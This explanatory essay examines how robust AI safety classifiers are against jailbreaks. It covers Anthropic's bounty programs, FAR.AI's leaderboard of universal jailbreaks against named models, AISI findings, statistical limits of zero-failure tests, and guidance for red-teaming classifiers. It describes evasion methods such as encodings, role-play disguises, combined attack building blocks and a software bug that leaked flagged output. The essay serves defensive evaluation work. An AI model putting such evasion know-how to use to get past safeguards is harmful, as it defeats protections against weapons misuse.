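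In the first test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 actively took part. Each had to use a single strategy to get a guarded model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as a model without safeguards would give. Participants knew the system's design and could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The paper's claim of "over 3,000" hours comes from the lower end of that interval.

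None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the graders required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. High-scoring reports often scored well more because of weaknesses in the automated grading, such as credit for very long answers, than because of dangerous content.

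One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error in the software around the output classifier. The error let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

This version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That rate is too high for a commercial product, so the 3,000 hours of testing are evidence that a very strict classifier can resist determined attackers, but they don't establish whether a usable one can.

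Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. This version covered only chemical weapons. With rules for all the subjects in the original test, the refusal rate was about 1.74%. In automated tests, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. However, the bounty participants had spent their 3,000 hours attacking only the prototype, and the automated attacks weren't tailored to the new version as theirs had been to the prototype.

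Anthropic put a guarded model online in February 2025 and invited the public to attack it. Anthropic's account, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people got past at least one of eight questions about chemical weapons. They spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered universal, and another used one that it considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

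The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could submit an answer to an automated grader and learn at once whether it was detailed enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated the accounts that kept triggering them and retrained them on what it found.

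### Does a partial jailbreak matter?

In these tests, anything short of a universal jailbreak counts as a success for the defence. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by that choice when the first results came out. He wrote on his blog that a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still have demonstrated "concerning gaps" in the protection.

Sharma and colleagues chose the universal standard because they were worried about people without expertise, who need help with many steps in a row and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. In their simple illustrative model, a project has N steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to each, the rate their most successful participant achieved. If the steps are independent and every one needs a detailed answer, the attacker's chance of completing ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

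That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. An attacker can look up some steps elsewhere or get them from another model. Willison's objection applies most strongly to a trained chemist who lacks one piece of a procedure, for whom a jailbreak that works on one question in ten may be enough. The universal standard suits the threat from novices, but a classifier that meets it could still do little to stop specialists.

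### Constitutional Classifiers++

Further testing at Anthropic found attacks that exploited the fact that the input and output classifiers each read only half of the exchange. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange. It was harder to evade but took 50% more compute to run.

To reduce computation, one system splits the work into two stages. A small classifier checks all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which decides whether to block it. A false alarm in the first stage wastes some computation but doesn't block anything, so that stage can have a low threshold for flagging traffic. About 10% of traffic went on to the larger classifier.

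The final version uses an activation probe as the cheap stage. At each token the probe computes

p = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of the guarded model's internal activations, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the total into a probability. The model has already computed a in order to write its answer, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations.

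Such a probe is hard to train because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and a probe trained to flag those would also flag many innocent users. The team therefore averages the score over 16 tokens and weights the error at each position in proportion to the exponential of that average. Positions with low average scores then have very little effect on training, while confident false alarms have a large one.

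When the probe passes an exchange on, the system combines its score with the larger classifier's, weighting them 0.55 and 0.45. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, this kind of combination did better than either part alone or two separate classifiers together. The errors of the probe and the larger classifier overlapped less than those of the two separate classifiers. But the test used old attacks, and an attacker who adapts can look for requests that fool both parts.

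Participants in a bounty program attacked all four systems. They had eight questions, and a high-risk failure was an attack that got at least half the detail of an unguarded model on more than five of them:

| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk failures | Failures per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
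| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with a probe (final) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The drop in cost is clearly large, but the drop in failures is less certain because the counts are so small. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The 12% figure assumes that queries are independent, which they aren't, since one participant may send thousands while developing a single attack.

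The test conditions also changed, mostly in the attackers' favor. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, showed participants the old questions with their grading criteria, and replaced four of the eight questions. The models that the classifiers protected also differed between tests. If these changes made attacks easier, the classifiers improved more than the table shows.

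The time attackers estimated they needed didn't rise steadily from system to system. Four attacks on the oldest system got answers to all eight questions, taking 27 hours each on average. The only attack that did so against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Finding a failure in the two-stage system took 33 hours on average, and finding the only one in the final system took 30. Nobody in the program got answers to all eight questions from the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts.

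In the bounty program, no single attack got the two-stage system to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for that system, although they needed automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty results are therefore less reassuring, because the program's participants were not the strongest attackers available. For the final system, Cunningham and colleagues report only the program's results.

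The later paper compares its final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the first paper, but most of that difference doesn't come from the new design. Its rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, and its two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. An average over all traffic can also hide errors that fall mostly on a small group of honest users, as with the toxicologist's questions. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, and the first paper found that extra refusals were more noticeable among questions about chemistry.

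### How much the attacker gives up

Disguising a request to get past a classifier may also make the answer worse, because a model that has to deal with a complicated disguise has less capacity left for the question. Researchers call this loss of quality a jailbreak tax.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much two of the attacks they had found on the older classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions on which random guessing scores 25%. The model got 74.2% right under normal conditions, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The first attack removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about 85%.

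This is a real protection, but attackers will choose attacks with a low tax, and Cunningham and colleagues expect people to find attacks that preserve more of the model's ability. Newer evidence suggests they have. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a May 2026 paper by Daniel Zhu and three others, examined how much ability frontier models lose under complex jailbreaks. According to a news summary, PulseAugur's *Advanced jailbreaks show minimal capability loss in frontier AI models*, the most sophisticated jailbreaks caused minimal loss. Operators therefore shouldn't count on the tax to make up for a classifier's misses.

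### Rising costs, for some models

The best evidence from outside the companies that attacks now take longer comes from the British government. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws on two years of tests of more than 30 AI systems. The institute compared how long its experts needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, and the newer one took 40 times as long. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

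The 40-fold figure concerns requests about biological misuse and compares only two models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that jailbreaks are taking longer to find for certain models and certain kinds of request. Its testers also found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. In February 2026, AISI reported that an automated attack could defeat safeguards of this kind too, so hours of expert work may become a poor measure of how difficult an attack is.

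In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at AISI, Xander Davies attributed models' improved resistance to jailbreaks to dedicated engineering. More capable models aren't automatically harder to jailbreak, and scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, measured the differences between companies. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, with a few of their own. They adapted the public ones because they expected companies to have already blocked the exact wording. A program combined these pieces at random into 1,000 attacks, and experts put together another 500. The team ran the attacks against four models in five domains: chemical weapons, biological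 weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
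| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

The figure for the last two models comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It is a statistical estimate of the least an attacker would probably have to spend if a universal jailbreak of this kind exists, not a price at which anyone broke the models. The estimate depends partly on how many attacks the team ran. All four figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

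The low prices are stronger evidence than the high ones, because a cheap attack that works proves a weakness, while a high price doesn't rule out a cheaper attack that wasn't tried. Timm and colleagues used only static attacks, leaving out every attack that learns from the target's responses. Many of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* had also passed static tests before anyone attacked them adaptively. The announcement describes the result as "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and the team uses the same attacks to define a minimum standard for safeguards.

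A company's newer model isn't always safer. The experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in each of the other domains they found as many or more in Grok 4.5. They also found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strong models.

### "Every defence breaks" and "defences cost more to break"

Both claims fit most of this evidence. Nasr and colleagues got past all 12 defences, AISI got past every system it tested, and experts got past Anthropic's two-stage classifier. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are exceptions, but only for the static attacks in FAR.AI's test. But the expert work needed to jailbreak the best-guarded models on the most dangerous subjects rose from minutes to hours, and to tens of hours in Anthropic's bounty programs. The disagreement is over how much this extra work is worth.

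Nasr and colleagues think a defence deserves little credit for merely making attacks harder. They argue that if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day, it offers nothing like the security of good encryption, which no available computer can break. This standard is fair for judging a claim that a defence is robust, but too strict for deciding whether an operator should use one, because most people who misuse a chat service have neither the computers nor the skill for such an attack. A defence that takes thirty hours of skilled work to break would stop many of them, particularly if the operator closes their accounts while they try, though a well-funded group could pay for the work.

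Specialists have become slightly more optimistic about these defences. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, has worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and was fairly pessimistic about them until recently, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

A typical attacker needs much less time than the person who discovers a universal jailbreak, because anyone who gets a copy can reuse what may have taken 30 hours to find. The jailbreak's value then depends on how long it keeps working, so how quickly the operator notices and fixes it matters as much as the classifier's original strength. Anthropic's tests don't measure this speed, because the company didn't change the classifiers during its public demonstration. Sangfor's 16-hour repairs suggest that retraining can be quick once someone has noticed the attack.

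An attacker can also switch models, so someone with access to all four in FAR.AI's comparison would face a cost of $58, however well the other companies had done. AISI estimated in late 2025 that models anyone can download were four to eight months behind the best commercial ones, and anyone running a downloaded model can leave out the classifier. For capabilities that downloadable models will soon have, a strong classifier on one company's service therefore delays attackers by some months.

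## What a test that finds no failure shows

A classifier that has blocked a thousand jailbreaks may still have a weakness, and a single successful jailbreak would prove that it does. Software testers have the same problem with fuzzers, which feed programs huge numbers of random inputs to try to make them crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites Hamlet and Taylor's argument that a tester who runs a fuzzer for a year without finding a vulnerability still can't claim with any confidence that none exists.

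When a test finds no failure, testers can put an upper bound on how often attacks like the ones they tried would succeed, and they can estimate how soon the next flaw will turn up. Both calculations depend on assumptions that real attackers often break.

### The rule of three

Let each attack in a test succeed with the same probability p, independently of the others. All n attacks then fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The tester looks for the value of p at which it falls to 5%:

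(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher success rate, the test would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. After 300 failed attacks the limit is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Doctors use the same rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some were reporting no deaths or even no complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients can rule out only a death rate above 3%.

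An upper limit on the miss rate is less reassuring when attackers can retry, since about 3,000 tries are usually enough to get past a detector that misses 0.1% of attacks. To rule out a miss rate of one in a million, testers would need three million attempts without a success.

The limit is also only an upper bound on the true rate, not an estimate of it. Suppose classifier A stops all of 300 attacks, while classifier B lets through 50 of 10,000. A buyer who compares A's limit of 1% with B's measured rate of 0.5% will prefer B, although A has no known failures and may only have had less testing. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that mixing methods like this can lead to incoherent comparisons. Drug regulators face a similar problem because they use the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety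 signals* notes that the rule can assign such a side effect a higher frequency than it really has.

Whether the attempts are independent matters even more. If a tester's 1,000 attempts are 20 tricks in 50 wordings each, and all the wordings of a trick succeed or fail together, the test has only 20 independent trials. The limit is then about 14%, not 0.3%.

### What the next trial will find

Most tests of a new detector do find failures, and the developer then wants to know how many kinds remain. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out a way to estimate this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Let f₁ be the number of kinds of failure that turned up exactly once in n trials. Then

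chance that the next trial finds a new kind ≈ f₁/n.

If 25 kinds of failure each turned up exactly once in 1,000 trials, the next trial has about a 2.5% chance of exposing a new kind. The number of kinds that turned up more than once doesn't affect this estimate.

This is because, if the 1,000 trials were shuffled, the last one would show a new kind of failure only if that kind appeared nowhere else in the list. That is true of 25 of the 1,000 trials, so the chance is 2.5%, and trial 1,001 has almost the same chance. The 2.5% is also roughly the failure rate that would remain if the developer could fix every known kind of failure perfectly without changing anything else.

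Böhme brought this method into software testing from ecology, where biologists use it to estimate how much of a forest's wildlife their sample has missed. Nearly all the information about undiscovered species comes from the rare ones. A tester who has seen every known failure ten times has probably found most of the failures that way of testing can find, but a tester who has seen nearly all of them only once still has many left to find.

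If a test finds no failures, f₁ is zero and so is the estimate, which is too optimistic. Böhme instead counts kinds of behaviour, such as the different paths a program takes through its code. An unseen failure would be a new kind of behaviour, so the chance of any new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance of a new failure. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends the same limit.

The Good–Turing estimate depends on what the tester counts as one kind of failure. If each successful wording counts as a separate kind, every kind appears only once and f₁/n equals the failure rate. If the tester counts every success as the same kind, "jailbreak", the estimate drops to zero at the second success. Software testers have natural units such as crash locations, but there is no agreed list of kinds of jailbreak, so a Good–Turing figure for a safety classifier means little without the tester's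 list.

### Why discovery has a long tail

Developers who fix flaws as they find them remove the easy-to-find ones first. The remaining flaws take the longest to find, and how fast the failure rate falls depends on how many of them there are.

Let λ be the rate at which testing finds a particular flaw, in discoveries per hour. Assume that the number of flaws with rates between λ and λ + dλ is (c/λ)dλ, where c is a constant. Every tenfold range of rates then contains about 2.3c flaws, so as many flaws take 1,000 to 10,000 hours to find as take 100 to 1,000 hours.

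A flaw survives t hours of testing with probability e^(−λt), and each survivor adds λ to the failure rate. The total that remains is

∫ λ × (c/λ) × e^(−λt) dλ = c ∫ e^(−λt) dλ = c/t,

where the integral runs over all rates from zero upward. The flaws that are hard to find contribute little each, but there are enough of them to make up for it.

With c = 2, the program fails once every 50 hours after 100 hours of testing and once every 500 hours after 1,000 hours. The developer finds about 4.6 flaws between hour 100 and hour 1,000. Finding another 4.6 takes ten times as much testing, from hour 1,000 to hour 10,000.

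Suppose a system has 100 flaws that are all equally easy to find, each turning up on average once per 1,000 hours of testing. Each flaw has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 hours, so there is a better than 99% chance that the developer has removed them all by then. Testing never reaches that level of confidence when there is a long tail of increasingly rare flaws.

In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability*, Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) derived the failure rate c/t without assuming a density. They started from the fact that developers remove bugs at the rate at which tests expose them, and showed that the failure rate cannot exceed a constant divided by t. They then argued that, with one test per unit of time, a large program stays close to this limit over a wide range of t, from well above its initial number of bugs to well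 below its number of possible inputs. The density c/λ follows from that.

Their result explains an engineering rule of thumb that software which must run for 10,000 hours between failures needs at least 10,000 hours of testing. It also fits the bug records of IBM's mainframe operating systems, which Edward Adams published in 1984. Brady and colleagues read those records as showing that the density follows 1/λ among the rarer bugs but falls faster, roughly as 1/λ^1.5, among the frequent ones.

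For a trained detector, c/t is only a reasonable first guess, because the derivation assumes that each repair removes one flaw and adds none. Retraining on one disguise can close hundreds of related gaps at once, as Sangfor's repairs seem to have done, but it can also open new ones.

### One attacker against ten million hours of testing

An attacker needs one flaw, but the defender has to find that same flaw first. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), put numbers on this. A large product has a million flaws, and each would turn up once per billion hours of testing. Together they turn up at a rate of

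1,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 per 1,000 hours,

so an attacker working alone in his spare time, for 1,000 hours a year, finds about one flaw a year. The defender has the source code, a large expert staff and ten million hours of testing a year. The chance that the defender has found the attacker's particular flaw is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%. (Anderson's paper prints 10%, and 100,000 flaws found by the defender, but its own premises give 1% and about 10,000.)

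Fixing those 10,000 flaws leaves 990,000. The attacker's average time to find a flaw rises from 1,000 hours to about 1,010, so ten million hours of work have delayed the attacker by about ten hours.

Anderson considered three ways a defender might overcome the attacker's advantage. Perhaps only 1% of the flaws matter for security, but then the attacker just needs 100 volunteers. A single repair might remove many flaws at once, as a new compiler could if half of them were the same kind of memory error. Or the developer could make the security-critical part small enough to test thoroughly, though Anderson doubted that the market would reward this. The second and third options roughly correspond to retraining a safety classifier against a whole family of disguises and limiting it to a few dangerous subjects.

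The ten-hour result depends on every flaw being equally hard to find. With the density c/λ, the attacker's expected wait after t hours of defensive testing is t/c, so it grows in proportion to the testing. If c were 1,000, the attacker would expect to wait 10,000 hours after ten million hours of testing. Real software can improve in this way. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found in 2006 that people disclosed new vulnerabilities in the core of the OpenBSD operating system at a falling rate over six years. A team can tell which case applies by logging the hours between discoveries. If the gaps aren't growing, fixing more flaws one at a time will do little to slow an attacker.

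### How much a handful of failures can show

The best classifiers now fail so few times in tests that much of any difference in their failure counts is due to chance. Cunningham and colleagues counted between one and 13 high-risk failures for each of Anthropic's four systems.

If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. Thirteen failures are then compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of anywhere from 6.9 to 22.2. Dividing by the number of queries turns this into a range for the rate. The ranges below are the author's arithmetic from the published counts, not figures from the paper:

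| System | High-risk failures | Queries | 95% range, failures per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

All four ranges overlap. The exchange classifier's measured rate is less than half that of the input and output classifiers, but if the two systems were equally robust, a result at least this favorable to the exchange classifier would occur about 25% of the time. Anthropic would have needed roughly 2.3 million queries on each system to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference of that size.

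Even these ranges are too narrow, because many of one participant's queries are variations on a single idea. If the 13 failures came from only five separate ideas, the range should be based on five. That range runs from 1.6 to 11.7, so the top is about seven times the bottom, compared with about three times for 13. A query is also an odd unit, since a single high-risk failure takes many queries. Counting participants and separate ideas would give better estimates, though the counts would be even smaller.

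### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Recording each attempt as a success or a failure throws information away. Language models answer partly at random, so one request may get a harmful answer once in a hundred tries and another once in a billion, and both will usually look safe in a single try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured these probabilities and used them to predict failures that a small test would miss. Their method has four steps:

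1. For each request in the test, estimate the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer.
2. Convert each p to the score −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line between those scores and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in use.

The line is straight if the scores have a Gumbel tail, as many common distributions do. Then −log p for the worst request shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 requests succeeds with probability 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should shrink by another third at 10,000 requests, which gives a probability of about 0.2%, and again at 100,000, which gives 1.7%. A tester who had tried each of the 1,000 requests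 once would very probably have seen no failures.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests, written by a language model, about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. The forecasts understated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

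A factor of ten is a generous margin, and some forecasts missed by far more. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, however, because the team usually measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

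The overall risk can be high even when the risk from each request is low. If 500,000 independent requests each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99%.

This improves on the rule of three, which only gives an upper bound on the failure rate for the sample and cannot use near misses. But it only accounts for an increase in the number of requests. The larger sets came from the same source as the small ones, nobody adapted the requests to the model's answers, and the team left changes in the kind of request to later work.

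### Attackers do not sample from the test

Every estimate so far describes the mix of attacks that the testers used, but it can be extended to other mixes. If an attacker tries each input at most r times as often as the testers did, the attacker's success rate is at most r times theirs, and the limit of 3/n becomes 3r/n.

If 30,000 attempts all fail, and 1% of them were requests hidden in computer code, the rule of three limits the overall success rate to 0.01%. An attacker who uses only code does so 100 times as often as the testers did (r = 100), so the limit for that attacker is 1%, the same as the 300 attempts with code would give alone. If the testers never tried code, r is infinite and the other attempts set no limit for that attacker.

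A new method can change all the discovery rates at once. Someone who has worked out where to look may need only a minute to find a flaw that random search would find once per billion hours. For example, a sender who has read the code of the spam filter that ignores order number 57 can get past it on the first try. Böhme saw a mild case of this with AFL, a fuzzer that changes its search as it learns. Ten minutes into a run, his formula predicted that the share of the program's code that AFL had exercised would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% over the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3%. Most of his other forecasts for that program were within one percentage point, and nothing in the first ten minutes indicated that this one would be so far off.

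Changing the tester can have the same effect. Brady and colleagues write from their own experience that a debugging team soon reaches diminishing returns, and that another tester given the "tested" software often finds important bugs quickly. By their analysis, testing removes only the minimum number of bugs needed to pass, and leaves all the bugs outside the testers' focus in place.

In a recent example, the bounty program for Anthropic's two-stage classifier received 569,000 queries, which produced no attack that got fully detailed answers to every question. Taken at face value, the rule of three puts the rate of such attacks below one per 190,000 queries. That limit applied only to the program's participants and the methods they used, so the universal jailbreaks that outside experts found don't contradict it.

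Testers could instead treat each attacking team as one trial. If ten independent teams, as skilled and well equipped as the attackers the operator fears, each spent a month on a classifier and all failed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the next such team's chance of success would be 26%.

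## How to test a safety classifier before release

A test that finds no failures only shows that the classifier withstood the attackers who took part and the methods they used, so the result's value depends largely on choices the developer makes before testing starts. Two sets of guidelines cover most of these choices. Carlini and colleagues based their 2019 checklist on mistakes they had found in evaluations of image defences. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) gives five steps for companies that guard language models against misuse. Companies should state what the safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

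Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist blindly. They expect some useless defences to satisfy every item, and some of the strongest known defences fail to satisfy all of them. A tester therefore needs to know the reason for each item.

### Name the harm and the attacker

The AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that companies turn their rules for users into requirements for safeguards and describe the attackers they have in mind. For example, "Users may not carry out cyberattacks" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks". A test can show that a safeguard fails such a requirement.

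*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes an attacker precisely enough to test against. The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer can use this description to decide how skilled and well funded the testers need to be. It leaves out specialists, who may need only one answer and so require a separate test.

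Experts then write harmful requests that cover each stage of such an attempt. The people who build the classifier shouldn't see these requests, because they could tune it to them. Timm and colleagues, who compared four companies' models for FAR.AI, looked for requests that an attacker couldn't make innocent by rewording. Someone who asks how to get a gun for shooting into a crowd can leave out the crowd and get the same answer, so blocking the first version achieves little. For half of their 360 requests, the team wanted technical questions with no plausible harmless purpose, and two outside experts rated each one. The experts agreed less on chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures often have legitimate uses.

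### Freeze the system and its false positive rate

If the classifier changes during the test, results from different weeks apply to different systems. The developer should therefore freeze the classifier, its threshold and the surrounding software, and let testers attack the complete product. An error in the software around Anthropic's output classifier let through text that the classifier had flagged, so a test of the classifier alone would have missed the error. A company may also sell one model with different safeguards on different platforms. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends separate results for each major version.

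The developer should set the false positive rate before the attacks begin, because any detector can stop more attacks by flagging more inputs. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful if it flags no harmless inputs, but useless if it flags many of them. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the results for every threshold, so that an operator can see how a stricter or looser setting would change the number of attacks caught and harmless inputs flagged.

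The share of harmless requests refused has to be measured on the whole system, using realistic requests. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around a small open model and set each adjustable threshold to block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. The complete stack refused 83% of the other harmless requests they tested, while measuring the layers one at a time would have predicted 60%. A threshold that blocks few harmless requests in one collection may block far too many in another.

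### Start with a floor

There is little point in paying experts to find a jailbreak that a cheap program can find. Timm and colleagues define a Minimal Standard to screen for such jailbreaks. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered jailbreak built from their 67 published building blocks can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. They treat failure as proof that a company's defences lag behind those its competitors already use. Passing proves much less, because all the attacks are static.

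The test saves money by dropping weak attacks early. It first tries each of the 1,500 attacks on eight requests in each of five domains. An attack that succeeds on at least half of a domain's requests is tried on 24 new ones, and if it again succeeds on at least half, it is tried on all 72 in that domain. The 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak applies to this last stage. The first stage uses 40 of the 360 requests, so it costs about a ninth as much as running every attack on all of them.

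Another benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures a system without attacks and then under attack, using the same criteria both times. According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, this makes the results directly comparable. Comparing them helps distinguish a model that is easy to jailbreak from one that answers even undisguised harmful requests.

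### Give outsiders inside knowledge

Real attackers outnumber testers and can keep trying for as long as the product is on sale, while testers have a few weeks. Giving testers extra knowledge makes up for some of that difference. They should know how the classifier works and, if possible, see its scores. In Clymer and colleagues' plan, testers can also use other AI models, spend a cash budget and buy jailbreaks on black markets. They can submit an answer for grading every five minutes and learn its score, which no real attacker could do. If an attack succeeds, the developer can repeat it without the extra help to see how much that help mattered.

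People who didn't build the classifier should test it. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks often fail because the tester made a correctable mistake in applying them. Builders who hope their defence works have little reason to look for that mistake. Tramèr and colleagues began each of their attacks by reading the defence for reasons it might fail. They then wrote an objective for the attack to optimise, chose a search method, and revised both after each failed attempt. FAR.AI, an outside tester, reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that it got past all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards, and that OpenAI addressed the weakness before release.

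Payment affects how hard testers try. Clymer and colleagues would give contractors a wage plus a bonus for successful evasions, and replace those who do much worse than the others. Contractors shouldn't own shares in the company, since a successful attack could delay a profitable release. Members of the public would earn money only for successful evasions.

A developer can also check how good the testers are by secretly including an older classifier with a known flaw. If the testers don't find the flaw, their failure to break the new classifier is weak evidence that it is secure. Carlini and colleagues advise a similar check for attacks, in which a new attack is first tried on defences already known to be weak.

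### Hold back whole families of attack

A classifier trained on role-play attacks may catch new role-play attacks and still miss encoded requests. Carlini and colleagues call it dangerous to test a defence only with the attacks used to train it, even if those were the strongest available. A developer should therefore keep entire attack methods out of training, such as every attack that uses an encoding, and have testers adapt those attacks to the finished classifier.

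The held-back attacks lose their value once the developer learns too much about them. SecureBio, which runs private tests for AI developers, describes several precautions in its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*. It keeps some tasks in reserve, gives companies only summary scores, and forbids them to train on its tests. It also puts canary strings in its files, which are unusual sequences of characters that make it easier to find out whether a file has leaked. If a classifier fails on a held-back method and the developer retrains it, the next test needs a different method.

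### Check the graders

An automatic grader's mistakes can hide successful attacks. Timm and colleagues compared their grader's verdicts with human labels on 600 answers. The grader counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If those error rates hold for every attack, an attack that works on 98% of requests will appear to work on 75%, so the team probably undercounted universal jailbreaks.

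Graders can also fail in less obvious ways, such as by refusing to judge an answer. The grader in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second grader found that 167 of those 240 were successful attacks. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points per defence. When given the same prompt twice, the original grader changed its verdict 4.7% of the time. One of the two researchers labelled 618 answers, most of them difficult, without seeing the automatic verdicts, and counted 494 successful attacks, compared with 402 in the automatic grading.

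Testers who are paid for high scores may learn to satisfy the grader without getting dangerous information. People should therefore read every important success. They should also read a random sample of the answers that the grader marked as failures, because reading only the successes would correct false alarms but would not find the successful attacks that the grader missed.

### Report effort as well as success

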